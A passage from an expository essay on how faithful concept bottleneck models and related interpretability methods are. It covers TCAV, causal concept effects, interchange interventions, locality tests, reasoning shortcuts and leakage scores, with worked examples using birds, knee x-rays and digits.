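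Removal has two further weaknesses. It deletes only what a linear probe can find, so a network could still use the property in a more complicated form. It can also delete too much. If a clinic's metal marker appeared in most x-rays with a bone spur, removing "bone spur" would also remove much of the information about the marker, and the drop in accuracy would look like evidence that the network used spurs. Elazar and colleagues check for this by giving the model the true values of the property again and retraining its last step. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 73.8 per cent for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also deleted other information.

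### Stripes, and bars that are mostly red

Concept activation vectors test a network's sensitivity to a concept without removing anything. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced them in a method called TCAV. To find out whether "striped" matters when a network recognises zebras, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, records the activity they produce in one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The concept activation vector for "striped", $v$, is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary.

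The next step is to work out what would happen to the network's score for "zebra" if the activity moved slightly in that direction. For a photograph $x$ with activity $z(x)$, and with $h$ for the part of the network that turns activity into the zebra score, the sensitivity is

$$S(x) = \nabla h(z(x)) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which this number is positive. Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times. They accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

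This does measure an effect on the output, but the direction may not represent the concept alone. If most of the striped pictures also showed grass, the vector for "striped" would partly point towards grass. Goyal, Feder and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019), using images of a single bar. They trained a network to classify the bar as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90 per cent of the horizontal bars and 10 per cent of the vertical ones were red, and the rest were green. The network still learned to ignore colour, and its prediction did not change when the researchers recoloured a bar. TCAV nevertheless gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible.

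They propose to measure the effect of changing the concept in the image itself. For a classifier $f$ and a yes-or-no concept $C$, the causal concept effect is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C=0)]$$

Here $I$ is the image, and $do(C=1)$ means making the concept present while leaving everything else unchanged. Comparing the network's outputs for red and green bars would mix the effect of colour with that of orientation. In a dataset where 60 per cent of horizontal and 40 per cent of vertical bars were red, that comparison gave a difference of 0.21 and TCAV gave 0.76, although the true effect of colour was zero. When the shares were 99 and 1 per cent, the network did rely on colour, with an effect of 0.58.

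The comparison is slightly unfair to TCAV, because its score counts only the direction of each effect. A network whose output changed by a billionth in every image would also score 1.0. But a reader who took 1.0 to mean "very important" would be badly misled.

The causal concept effect is easy to measure when a computer draws the images, but much harder to measure for photographs. Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce pairs of images that differ in one concept. For the bars with an effect of 0.58, the estimate was 0.59 when the model generated both images and 0.30 when it altered existing ones. Goyal and colleagues also assume that one concept can change while all others stay the same, which is false when concepts exclude each other.

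For a concept bottleneck model, the measure also doesn't separate the paths through which a change to the input can affect the output. If someone erased a spur from an x-ray and the grade fell, the effect might have gone through the spur score or through a side channel. Finding out which requires a change inside the model.

### Swapping a value between two inputs

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe a test that checks a whole account of how a network reaches its answer. Their example is a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. Someone suspects that it first computes $x + y$ and then adds $z$. The test goes as follows:

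1. Write the suspicion down as a small causal model, in which $s = x + y$ and the output is $s + z$.
2. Pick the place in the network, $L$, that is supposed to hold $s$.
3. Run the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6), and record the activity at $L$ each time.
4. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the activity at $L$ with the activity from (4, 5, 6).
5. Make the same swap in the causal model, which gives (4 + 5) + 3 = 12, and check that the network also outputs 12.

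If the network ignored the activity at $L$, it would still output 6, however well a probe could read $x + y$ there. If $L$ held only $x$, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. This swap is called an interchange intervention. When every swap gives the predicted result, the causal model is a "causal abstraction" of the network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) say in a follow-up paper, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, that such a model is a faithful interpretation in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. There are usually too many pairs of inputs to try them all, so they test a random sample and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted result.

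A network can get every answer right and still fail this test. The follow-up paper gives the example of a tiny network that should say "yes" only if two inputs, $a$ and $b$, are both 1. It computes two internal values and says "yes" if they add up to more than 1:

$$h_1 = 0.45a + 0.05b, \qquad h_2 = 0.05a + 0.5b$$

When both inputs are 1, the sum is 1.05, and otherwise it is at most 0.55, so the network is always right. The natural account is that $h_1$ stands for $a$ and $h_2$ stands for $b$. One test is to run the network on $a = 0, b = 1$, but take $h_1$ from a run on $a = 1, b = 0$. If the account is right, both inputs now count as 1 and the network should output "yes". But the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so it outputs "no". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail this way, which gives an accuracy of 81.25 per cent.

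### Training a network to pass

Geiger and colleagues then turn the test into a training method. For a pair of inputs, they make the same swap in the causal model and in the network, and penalise the network if its output differs from the causal model's. If this loss reaches zero for all pairs, the causal model is guaranteed to be an abstraction of the network. In the tiny example, one training step raises $h_1$ and $h_2$ enough for all 32 swaps to succeed, without changing the network's ordinary answers.

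A larger experiment is more directly relevant to concept labels. Each image showed four handwritten digits in a grid, and the top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. The researchers trained one network only on the answers. They trained another so that a linear classifier could identify each digit from the matching quarter of an early layer, which resembles training on concept labels. They trained a third using swaps between images.

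On the training images, 88.8 per cent of swaps gave the predicted result in the first network. Training with labels for the four digits gave 89.4 per cent, so the labels made the digits available but hardly changed how the network used them. Training on swaps gave 99.5 per cent. The digit labels did not have to pass through a bottleneck, so the result shows the limits of labels alone, not of a full concept bottleneck model.

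The test images put digits in positions where the training images never had them. Both networks without swap training got 0 per cent of the answers right. In the paper's best-known result, a network with swap training got 93.9 per cent right, and 94.9 per cent of swaps succeeded. But this version also moved digits between positions, so training exposed the network to digits in new positions. When swaps were limited to the same position, the network got 0.09 per cent of the answers right, and 16.9 per cent of swaps succeeded. Causal training made the explanation accurate on familiar data, but that accuracy carried over to new data only when training included swaps between positions.

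In another task, where a network follows commands in a simple grid world, adding labels for intermediate steps raised the share of successful swaps from 44 to 68 per cent for commands with new colours, compared with 71 per cent for swap training. Training on concept labels can therefore lead a network to use the concepts as intended, but whether it has done so still needs to be checked.

### A bone spur that decides one answer in three

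The same test applies to concept interventions. Suppose a model decides whether a knee is severely affected from a yes-or-no concept $c$, "bone spur", and a side-channel value $r$ that can be −1, 0 or 1. It answers "severe" if the following logit is positive:

$$\text{logit} = 2(2c - 1) + 6r$$

| Side channel | No spur ($c=0$) | Spur ($c=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| $r=-1$ | −8, not severe | −4, not severe |
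| $r=0$ | −2, not severe | 2, severe |
| $r=1$ | 4, severe | 8, severe |

The spur decides the answer only when $r$ is 0. Suppose that the three values of $r$ are equally common whether or not there is a spur, that the formula gives the right answer whenever $c$ is right, and that the concept predictor gets $c$ wrong for 12 per cent of knees. The model is then wrong for the 4 per cent of knees where $c$ is wrong and $r = 0$. If a radiologist corrects every wrong $c$, accuracy rises from 96 to 100 per cent, and no correction makes a right answer wrong.

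This model does very well when judged by its response to corrections, as Koh and colleagues judged theirs. But the explanation "severe because there is a bone spur" is false for every knee with $r = 1$. If one of these knees has a spur, replacing its value of $c$ with that of a knee without a spur lowers the logit from 8 to 4, which still means "severe". Across all pairs of knees that differ in $c$, this swap changes the answer only a third of the time.

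The spur did still contribute, since without it the model's probability of "severe" falls from 0.9997 to 0.98. An explanation limited to this effect would be faithful. So would the account "severe if $r$ is 1, or if $r$ is 0 and there is a spur", which holds under every possible swap. The test can only reject a particular explanation, and a list of concept scores is often too vague to test until someone specifies what should happen when a score changes.

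Ordinary data may not reveal the problem. If $r$ were 1 in every knee with a spur and −1 in every other knee, the explanation "severe if and only if there is a spur" would match all the model's answers, even though swapping $c$ would never change any of them.

Swaps can also expose leakage in a model with no side channel. In the beak example, an account based on the concept "has a beak" implies that exchanging the two species' scores should make no difference, but the model's answers switch. This test works only if the account uses the true concept labels. If it used the scores instead, with the label predictor as the causal model, every strict bottleneck would pass automatically.

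### Making ordinary networks correctable

If a response to corrections doesn't require the right kind of explanation, it may not require a concept bottleneck either. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), developed a way to correct the concepts of an ordinary trained network. They train a probe $q$ to read the concepts from the activity $z$ in one layer. When a doctor supplies concept values $c'$, such as "fracture present", they look for new activity $z'$ that the probe reads as $c'$ but that stays close to the original:

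$$\min_{z'} \; \lambda L_C\big(q(z'), c'\big) + d(z, z')$$

The first term measures how far the probe's reading is from the doctor's values, the second measures the distance from the original activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The later layers then compute a new answer from $z'$. Laguna and colleagues measure how well this works by intervenability, the average fall in the model's loss after a correction, which is the previous section's intervention harm with the sign reversed. They also train for intervenability by adjusting the later layers to make the answers computed from edited activity as accurate as possible.

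They tried the method on chest x-rays from a hospital in Boston. The network predicted whether the radiologist's report contained any finding, and the concepts were 13 other labels from the report. Correcting the concepts didn't help the original network. After the extra training it helped noticeably, and the network did better than a concept bottleneck model trained for the purpose.

The probe's average AUC for the concepts was almost the same before the extra training (0.743) and after it (0.744), as expected, since the training changed neither the layer nor the probe. The network therefore contained the same information about the concepts throughout, and only its response to that information changed. This may be the clearest evidence from concept-based models that a concept can be readable without being usable.

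The extra training needs few concept labels. On artificial data, 50 labelled examples were enough for corrections to have a clear effect. The method also worked when the concept set left out 90 of the 120 properties that determined the answer. The ordinary network was more accurate than a concept bottleneck model on this data, both before and after the extra training.

A correctable network of this kind may still not use the concepts when nobody corrects it. The extra training rewards good answers from edited activity, but the activity from an ordinary x-ray reaches the later layers unedited, with all the other information it contains. Like the model with the bone spur, the network could respond well to corrections and still decide most cases without relying on the concepts.

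Low intervenability is ambiguous too. As *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* points out, correcting concepts that a network already represents almost perfectly shouldn't change its predictions much, even if the network depends on them completely. Replacing a concept with random values and seeing how much worse the answers become, a variation the paper mentions, would better show whether the network uses that concept.

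### Causes in the model and causes in the world

De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) use "causal" for a different aim in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*. They want a model's reasoning to follow the causes of the disease or other phenomenon it predicts. An ordinary bottleneck model might cite both "smoker" and "cough" as reasons for a diagnosis of lung cancer, and a reader could wrongly conclude that treating the cough would lower the risk of cancer.

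Their model arranges the concepts and the answer in a graph, with arrows from causes to effects, and predicts each variable from its direct causes. If nobody can supply the graph, an algorithm proposes one from the data. A language model with access to scientific papers then decides any arrows that can't be determined from the data. It answers each question ten times, and the most common answer is used. Correcting one concept also changes the concepts that depend on it.

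As with swelling in the knee example, an explanation that cites the cough may still be faithful to the model. But a model can also follow the right causes and give an incomplete explanation. In this design, the value of each variable is a weighted sum of its causes,

$$V_i = \sum_j \theta_{ij} V_j$$

but a neural network chooses the weights $\theta_{ij}$ afresh for every input. Two patients who both smoke might have weights of 3 and −3 on "smoker", for reasons that only the image contains. The graph would be right about medicine, while much of what decided the answer would be in the weights. De Felice and colleagues prove that the model can approximate any relationship whatever the graph, which helps its accuracy but also means that good accuracy is no evidence for the graph. They don't claim to have found the true causal equations, only an approximation good enough to predict the results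 of interventions.

### What causal tests take for granted

The result of a causal test depends on where the researcher thinks the concept is in the network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses swap training to predict blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes, notes that different ways of matching the causal model to the network can give different results. Geiger and colleagues found that their method failed on the digit grids when they matched the digits to layers near the output. A failed swap may therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or that the researcher looked in the wrong place. Concept bottleneck models have an advantage because their design fixes a place for each concept.

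The choice of inputs matters as much. If every x-ray with a bone spur also had the metal marker, a spur score that responded only to the marker would pass every swap test.

The most serious objection is that swaps can put a network into a state that no real input would produce. In the tiny "yes" or "no" network, $h_1 = 0.45$ occurs only when $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and $h_2 = 0.5$ only when $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, so the failed swap combined two values that never occur together. One could argue that the network's behaviour in that state is no evidence of how it handles real inputs.

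Researchers could test only combinations that do occur, but they would lose the most informative cases. When the side channel always agrees with the bone spur, only an unnatural combination can show which of the two the model relies on. The objection is also weaker for concept bottleneck models than for other networks because, as Verghese and colleagues suggest, users' corrections can create unnatural combinations too. A radiologist therefore needs to know what the model will do with them.

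## Does a concept score respond to the concept in the input?

Swapping values inside a network shows how the network uses a concept score, but not what in the image produced that score. A "black wings" score might depend on the wings, the shape of the whole bird or the sky behind it. Most of the evidence comes from images of birds, where the labels make it especially hard to tell what a score depends on.

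### Reading the wing from the species

Because every bird of a species has the same 112 concept labels, a network that recognised the species could get them all right without looking at the wings. It would also do well when it chose the wrong species, because species that are easy to confuse share most of their attributes. Suppose it misidentifies 20 per cent of the birds, and that the species it chooses instead differs from the right one in 17 of the 112 labels. Its concept error would be

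$$0.20 \times \frac{17}{112} \approx 3.0\%$$

The joint model that Koh and colleagues trained misidentified 19.9 per cent of the birds and had a concept error of 3.1 per cent. A model that only recognised species could plausibly match that concept error. The concept accuracy of their model therefore can't rule out that it worked this way, but it doesn't show that it did, because the figure of 17 is invented.

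*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) compared the species labels for 17 attributes with the labels that workers had given to individual photographs. When the species label was "present", the photograph's label agreed only 57.5 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from careless labelling, but sometimes the part is hidden or the bird doesn't look like most of its species. In those photographs, training on the species label penalises a network for reporting what is visible and rewards it for the shortcut of recognising the species.

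### Maps of the pixels that matter

Margeloiu and colleagues looked for this problem with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a network's output. Their main method, integrated gradients, gradually changes a baseline image $x'$ into the photograph $x$ and adds up the effect of each pixel along the way. For concept $j$, the contribution of pixel $i$ is

$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_j\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

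The saliency map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird. The maps for "leg colour" missed the leg with all three saliency methods. All the maps came from training photographs in which the model had predicted the concept correctly.

The results were similar for joint and independent models. An independent model's concept predictor learns only from concept labels, so joint training can't be the whole explanation. These maps show only birds. For knees, Margeloiu and colleagues measured how well single concepts predicted the grade, which doesn't show whether the spur score responds to a spur.

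Saliency maps are themselves explanations added after training, and they can be wrong. The simplest kind measures the effect of a tiny change to each pixel. If either wing alone is enough to push a score to its maximum, a tiny change to one wing has no effect, and the map leaves out both. Integrated gradients avoids this problem but depends on the baseline image it compares the input with. With a black baseline, it gives every black pixel a contribution of zero, so a black wing would never appear on the map. Margeloiu and colleagues used random noise as a baseline, but they still suspect existing saliency methods are poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

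### Hiding the tail

A more direct test is to change part of the image and see whether the score changes. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that determines it. It then measures in three ways whether the concept's score depends on anything else.

The first measure looks for the worst case. An algorithm alters the pixels outside the local region $\mathcal{L}_j(x)$ so as to change the score as much as possible:

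$$\max_{x'} \; |g_j(x') - g_j(x)| \quad \text{where } x' \text{ equals } x \text{ inside } \mathcal{L}_j(x)$$

The second compares the image with other real images that have the same label for the concept, and takes the largest difference in score. This is weaker evidence about which part of the image the network uses, because the wing differs between the images as well as the background. A large difference may only mean that the model gives different scores to wings with the same label.

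The third measure covers part of the image with a black patch. It compares the effect of hiding the concept's own region with the effect of hiding an unrelated concept's region.

Raman and colleagues first used simple drawings with up to eight positions, each containing a triangle or a square. The shapes were independent of each other, so looking at one position gave a network no information about the shape at another. They trained networks with three to seven layers, and all of them identified every shape correctly. But worst-case changes outside the local region still moved the concept scores by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in the seven-layer networks. When the networks were trained to resist such changes, the average movement was still between 0.6 and 0.9.

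Those changes are adversarial, and the patches give different results. The table shows the average change in a concept's score for standard concept bottleneck models and concept embedding models. In the everyday scenes, the concepts are ten kinds of object, such as bowls and spoons.

| Images | Model | Own region hidden | Unrelated region hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings | Standard | 0.500 | 0.052 |
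| Drawings | Concept embedding | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Birds | Standard | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Everyday scenes | Standard | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Everyday scenes | Concept embedding | 0.024 | 0.020 |

On the drawings, the standard model mostly used the right shape, although an adversarial change elsewhere in the drawing could override it. On the bird photographs, hiding the part named by a concept affected its prediction only slightly more than hiding a different part. In one photograph, covering the tail didn't change the predicted tail colour.

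Even a perfect detector might have a low figure in the column for its own region, because most attributes are absent from most birds, and hiding a wing that isn't red shouldn't make it look red. But a perfect detector's figure for unrelated regions should be close to zero, and the standard bird model's was 0.107. Patches in the average colour of the training images gave similar results, so the black colour of the original patches probably wasn't the cause.

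Raman and colleagues suggest concept embedding models as a partial remedy, because the models' worst-case figure on the drawings was 0.72 rather than 1.00. But in the patch test, hiding an unrelated shape changed the concept embedding model's score almost as much as hiding the right one. I would give the patch test more weight, since few users will meet an image altered to fool the model.

These tests can find problems that tests for leakage miss. Raman and colleagues measured how well one concept's score predicted other concepts. The result hardly varied with network depth, while the worst-case figure varied a great deal.

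They also prove that a model can predict a concept accurately from other concepts alone. Suppose it already knows some concepts perfectly and has $s$ rules such as "if the belly is white, the throat is white". Each rule applies to at least a share $\beta$ of the images, and is wrong in at most a share $\alpha$ of the cases where it applies. If the model uses the first rule that applies, its error is at most

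$$\alpha + (1 - \beta)^s$$

With ten rules that each apply to 30 per cent of images and are right 95 per cent of the time, the bound is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 8 per cent. The proof assumes that the rules apply independently of each other, which is doubtful for the attributes of birds. Even without that assumption, when other concepts predict a concept well, training does little to make the network detect the concept itself.

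### Right sums from wrong digits

Training can also attach the wrong meaning to a concept. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies models that read concepts from an image and then apply fixed rules to them, such as addition. These models usually learn from the final answers, without concept labels, so they can learn a reasoning shortcut, a way of reading concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but does not recover the true concepts.

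Suppose a network is trained to add pairs of handwritten digits, and the only sums in the training data are 0 + 3, 1 + 2 and 3 + 3. A network that classifies every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1 gets all of them right, because 2 + 1 is also 3. Given two 1s, it would output 4 instead of 2. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes a similar swap of 1 and 2, and traces such shortcuts to symmetries in the rules.

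More data can rule out shortcuts if one network reads each digit separately. When the data include every pair, the pairs of equal digits determine the value the network must give each digit. Its value for a 7, for example, must make 14 when added to itself. But a network that reads both images together could still label a 3 and a 5 as "4 and 4". Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of model on all possible pairs. Between 83 and 100 per cent of the models learned a shortcut when they read the two digits together, depending on the kind, and none did when they read each digit separately.

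Concept labels can remove shortcuts, and in a small example we can count how many. Suppose a task asks whether an odd number of three yes-or-no concepts are present. There are eight possible combinations of the concepts, and for each one, four readings give the right answer. A model could therefore read the concepts in 4⁸ = 65,536 ways and always answer the task correctly, but only one of those ways reads every concept correctly. Labels for one concept leave two readings for each combination, or 2⁸ = 256 ways in total. Labels for two concepts leave only the correct one.

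Partial labels worked less well in practice. In one experiment, the models saw only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, all with both digits even or both odd. Without concept labels, the three kinds of model had F1 scores between 85 and 99 per cent for the sums and below 1 per cent for the digits. Partial concept labels raised the digit score to 21.5 per cent for one kind and left the others near zero. When the researchers also encouraged the models to use all the digits equally often, the digit scores rose to 88, 41.5 and 98.6 per cent.

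The same pattern appeared in real driving scenes with 21 concepts, such as whether the road is clear. Concept labels raised the concept F1 score from 39.4 to 60.5 per cent, while the score for choosing the right action fell from 71.4 to 68.2 per cent.

A concept bottleneck model normally has labels for every concept, so it can't simply swap 1 and 2. Marconato and colleagues prove that only the correct reading is possible if the labels cover every concept in every possible combination. The bird data have one list of labels per species, so they contain at most 200 of the 2¹¹² (about 5 × 10³³) possible combinations. The labels therefore don't determine what the model will do with a combination it has never seen, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

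The proof also assumes that everything in the image apart from the concepts varies independently of them. This assumption fails if a clinic's metal marker appears mainly in x-rays with bone spurs, so the spur score could depend on the marker even with complete labels.

### Exchanging parts between models

If "black wings" means the same thing in two separately trained models, the label predictor of one should work with the concept predictor of the other. In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) tested this by training five joint models from different starting points and swapping their predictors.

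On birds, the exchange made almost no difference. Accuracy averaged 70.7 per cent with the original pairs and 70.2 per cent with the exchanged ones. They also used drawings of coloured shapes, with ten concepts and five possible answers, and varied the weight on the concept loss:

| Weight on concept loss | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, exchanged pairs | Agreement with concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|
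| 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

With five possible answers, guessing would be right about 20 per cent of the time. At the lowest weight, the models in each pair still answered almost every question correctly, but they were in effect using a private code, and the concept names had become meaningless.

One remedy is to train a single concept predictor with five label predictors, hiding a random fifth of the concept scores from each. Any private code must then work for all five label predictors. At the middle weight, this raised accuracy after an exchange from 26.1 to 48.6 per cent, but at the lowest weight it raised it only from 20.5 to 27.1 per cent.

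The good result on birds shows that the models share a code, but that code could represent the species rather than the individual concepts. If five networks each identified a crow and then output the standard list of concepts for crows, they would be interchangeable even if none of them used any information from the wing. The test can detect a concept predictor whose outputs mean something different from the others', but not a shortcut that all of them have learned.

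Disagreement between the models is still a useful warning. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, an all-black bird, the five models' probabilities for "grey legs" ranged from 0.02 to 0.99, and the label predictor then named the wrong species.

### Networks that point to a picture

Prototype networks are meant to show what a score responds to by replacing the concept's name with a picture. The best-known example is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2019). Rudin recommends this kind of network for images. Each ProtoPNet prototype corresponds to a patch of a training photograph, and the user sees that patch beside the most similar patch of the new photograph.

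ProtoPNet shows where in the image the match occurred, which a score called "black wings" does not. But a matched picture of a wing can mislead just as the word "wing" can, because the network compares its own internal descriptions of the patches, and two patches can be close by that measure without looking alike to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues showed in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021) that specially designed noise, and even the traces left by ordinary JPEG compression, could lead ProtoPNet to matches that made no sense to a human viewer.

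### Playing cards and chest x-rays

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, blame the bird labels rather than the design of the models. They argue that a concept predictor will use the right part of the image if the labels describe each image accurately and the concepts appear in varied combinations.

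One test of this used pictures of three playing cards. The concepts were the individual cards, and the task was to name the poker hand. In one version, the cards were drawn at random from all 52. In another, each type of hand always used the same three cards, just as each bird species always has the same attributes. Concept accuracy was above 99.9 per cent in both.

They then used a saliency method to measure how much of the evidence for each card came from that card. With random cards, the share was between 70 and 80 per cent for most concepts. For an ordinary network trained without concept labels, it was 30 to 40 per cent, about what we'd expect if the evidence were spread evenly over three cards. With fixed hands, the share was low for most concepts. The two and four of hearts, for example, only ever appeared together, so training didn't require the network to tell them apart. The share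 was higher for the four of clubs and the four of spades, which appeared in more than one type of hand.

This is good evidence that the data matter, and the clear difference between the versions suggests that the saliency method was measuring something real. The drawings of triangles and squares, which had independent concepts and accurate labels for each image, also suggest that the data matter, without relying on saliency maps. Hiding the right shape had about ten times the effect of hiding a wrong one.

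The results on chest x-rays were mixed. Furby and colleagues trained models on labels for individual x-rays and compared the saliency maps with regions that radiologists had outlined. Even for the best concept, just under 40 per cent of the evidence came from the outlined region. They also trained models on x-rays grouped so that all those in a class had the same labels. Those models used much the same area for every concept, but they still scored better on some concepts, such as "lung opacity", perhaps because that area happened to overlap the right one.

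The x-ray labels were imperfect. A program had extracted them from radiologists' reports, and Furby and colleagues counted uncertain findings as present. The experiment therefore doesn't refute their claim about accurate labels, but it suggests that the conditions they describe are hard to meet in medicine.

### A blue jay with a yellow crown

To tell whether a concept score responds to a bird's wings or to its species, we need images of birds whose wings don't match their species. Bader and colleagues created such mismatches with an image generator. When asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown, the generator tended to draw an ordinary blue jay, so they had it produce two images at once from the same random noise, one of a blue jay and one of a bird with a yellow crown. In the early steps they averaged the two wherever they were similar, so that the crown carried over to the blue jay, and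 then let them develop separately.

A second model checked each image for the new attribute, and people checked samples of the result. The final set has 38,400 images that combine 33 species with 32 attributes. Bader and colleagues then tested whether each concept bottleneck model detected the new attribute and stopped reporting the old one.

| Model | Training labels | New attribute detected | Old attribute dropped |
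|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Species | 40.8% | 51.6% |
| Joint | Species | 34.3% | 54.0% |
| Concept embedding | Species | 45.7% | 87.2% |
| Independent | Each photograph | 32.8% | 73.6% |
| Joint | Each photograph | 27.1% | 67.1% |
| People | – | 94.0% | 96.8% |

The first two models predicted the same attributes correctly about 96 per cent of the time on ordinary test photographs, but on the altered birds they still predicted the old attribute almost half the time. For the altered blue jay, one model predicted exactly the attributes of a normal blue jay, including the blue crown.

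Either column alone can mislead, because a model that reported every attribute as absent would get 0 per cent in the first and 100 per cent in the second. A model that ignored the image and answered "present" at random would get two figures that add up to 100. For the independent and joint models trained on species labels, the sums are 92 and 88. The concept embedding model's sum is 133, so it responds to the change, though far less than people do, whose sum is 191.

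Labels for each photograph did not solve the problem, since they made the models better at dropping the old attribute but worse at detecting the new one. This counts against a simple version of Furby and colleagues' reply. It isn't a fair test of the full version, because the labels for individual photographs are noisy and real blue jays still all have blue crowns, so the concepts remain correlated.

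Some of the failure may come from the images being artificial. Bader and colleagues compared the generated images with real photographs, and generated images of unaltered birds would be a better control. But they used only species that a separate classifier recognised in every generated test image, so the birds must look fairly realistic. Poor image quality also wouldn't easily explain why models predict a blue crown for a bird whose crown is yellow.

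A decisive test would extend this experiment to every concept and to the things that usually accompany it. It could use the causal concept effect from the previous section, with the concept score in place of the final answer. For a change to concept $i$, the effect on the score for concept $j$ is

$$E_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[g_j(x) \mid do(C_i = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[g_j(x) \mid do(C_i = 0)]$$

If a score between 0 and 1 responds only to its own concept, $E_{jj}$ should be close to 1 and $E_{ij}$ close to 0 for every other concept. For a wing-colour score that recognises the species instead, $E_{jj}$ would be close to 0, because changing only the wing colour doesn't change the species. The test would also have to vary the species and the background while keeping the wings the same.

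For knees, this would mean editing x-rays to add or remove a bone spur, with radiologists checking that nothing else had changed, and separately adding or removing the metal marker. If the spur score changed with the spur but not with the marker, a radiologist would have good reason to treat it as a measure of bone spurs, at least for x-rays like those in the test.

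## Can the extra information be measured and removed?

A spur score that rises and falls with real bone spurs can still carry other information about the knee. A builder who wants to remove that information first needs a way to measure it. Researchers have proposed several measures, but these can give conflicting results for the same model. The best-tested remedy slows computation more than it reduces accuracy.

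### Two scores for leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define one score for information about the answer and another for information about other concepts. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) is the amount by which a concept score reveals more about the answer than the true concept label does:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \frac{1}{H(y)}\,\max\big(0,\; I(y; \hat{c}_i) - I(y; c_i)\big)$$

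Dividing by $H(y)$, the uncertainty about the answer, keeps the result between 0 and 1. A negative difference counts as zero, because it means the model detects the concept poorly.

In the beak example, $H(y)$ is 1 bit. The score gives all of it and the label gives none, so the CTL is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value.

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) compares how much two concept scores reveal about each other with how much their true labels do. It uses a scaled mutual information $N$, which also lies between 0 and 1:

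$$N(a, b) = \frac{I(a; b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}, \qquad \text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; N(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - N(c_i, c_j)\big)$$

If bone spurs and narrowed joints really do occur together, $N(c_i, c_j)$ allows for it, and only the excess counts as leakage.

Parisini and colleagues describe a whole model by averaging each leakage score over all its concepts, which can hide a serious leak. In a model with 112 concepts, one concept score that completely revealed the answer would add at most 1/112, or about 0.009, to the average CTL. They also report leakage for each concept, and found that it was often uneven.

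### What the scores predict

To check that these numbers are meaningful, Parisini and colleagues compared them with the effect of correcting every concept. They trained a new label predictor on the true concept labels and measured its accuracy. They then gave the true concept labels to the model's own label predictor and subtracted its accuracy from the new predictor's. A large gap means that the model's label predictor had learned to use inputs that differ from the true concepts.

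Ordinary accuracy can fail to reveal leakage. On Shapes3D, the synthetic images of simple objects, two jointly trained models differed only in the weight on the concept loss (0.1 and 0.01), and both got every concept and every answer right. When all the concepts were corrected, the model with the weight of 0.1 lost no accuracy, while the other fell 67 percentage points short of the fresh label predictor. That second model was also leakier by both the CTL and the ICL.

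Across eight datasets, the correlation between a model's CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49, on photographs of skin lesions, to 0.84. It was 0.72 on birds. An older measure, which involves training small networks to predict each concept from the scores of the other concepts, correlated less strongly with the loss on every dataset, and not at all on the skin lesions. The ICL was less consistent, and the older measure slightly outperformed it on three of the synthetic datasets.

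A correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between models. The synthetic results may also make the scores look better than they are, since those models differed mainly in the weight on the concept loss and in whether they passed on probabilities or logits, and a builder already knows both settings. A score would be more useful if it could identify the leakier of two models with the same settings.

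The loss of accuracy is itself an imperfect standard. In the beak example, a fresh label predictor trained on the true labels could only guess, with 50 per cent accuracy. The leaky model also gets 50 per cent after correction, so the gap is zero although the leakage is total. Parisini and colleagues acknowledge that a poor response to corrections proves that a model leaks, but that a model can also leak and still respond well.

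### How a simple label predictor causes leakage

Parisini and colleagues identify four main causes of leakage, including joint training with too little weight on the concept loss, an incomplete concept set, and concept scores that can hold more information than their labels. Scores expressed as logits leaked more than scores expressed as probabilities. Raising the weight on the concept loss reduced leakage but never eliminated it. At very high weights, some models failed to learn the task, and in others leakage rose again.

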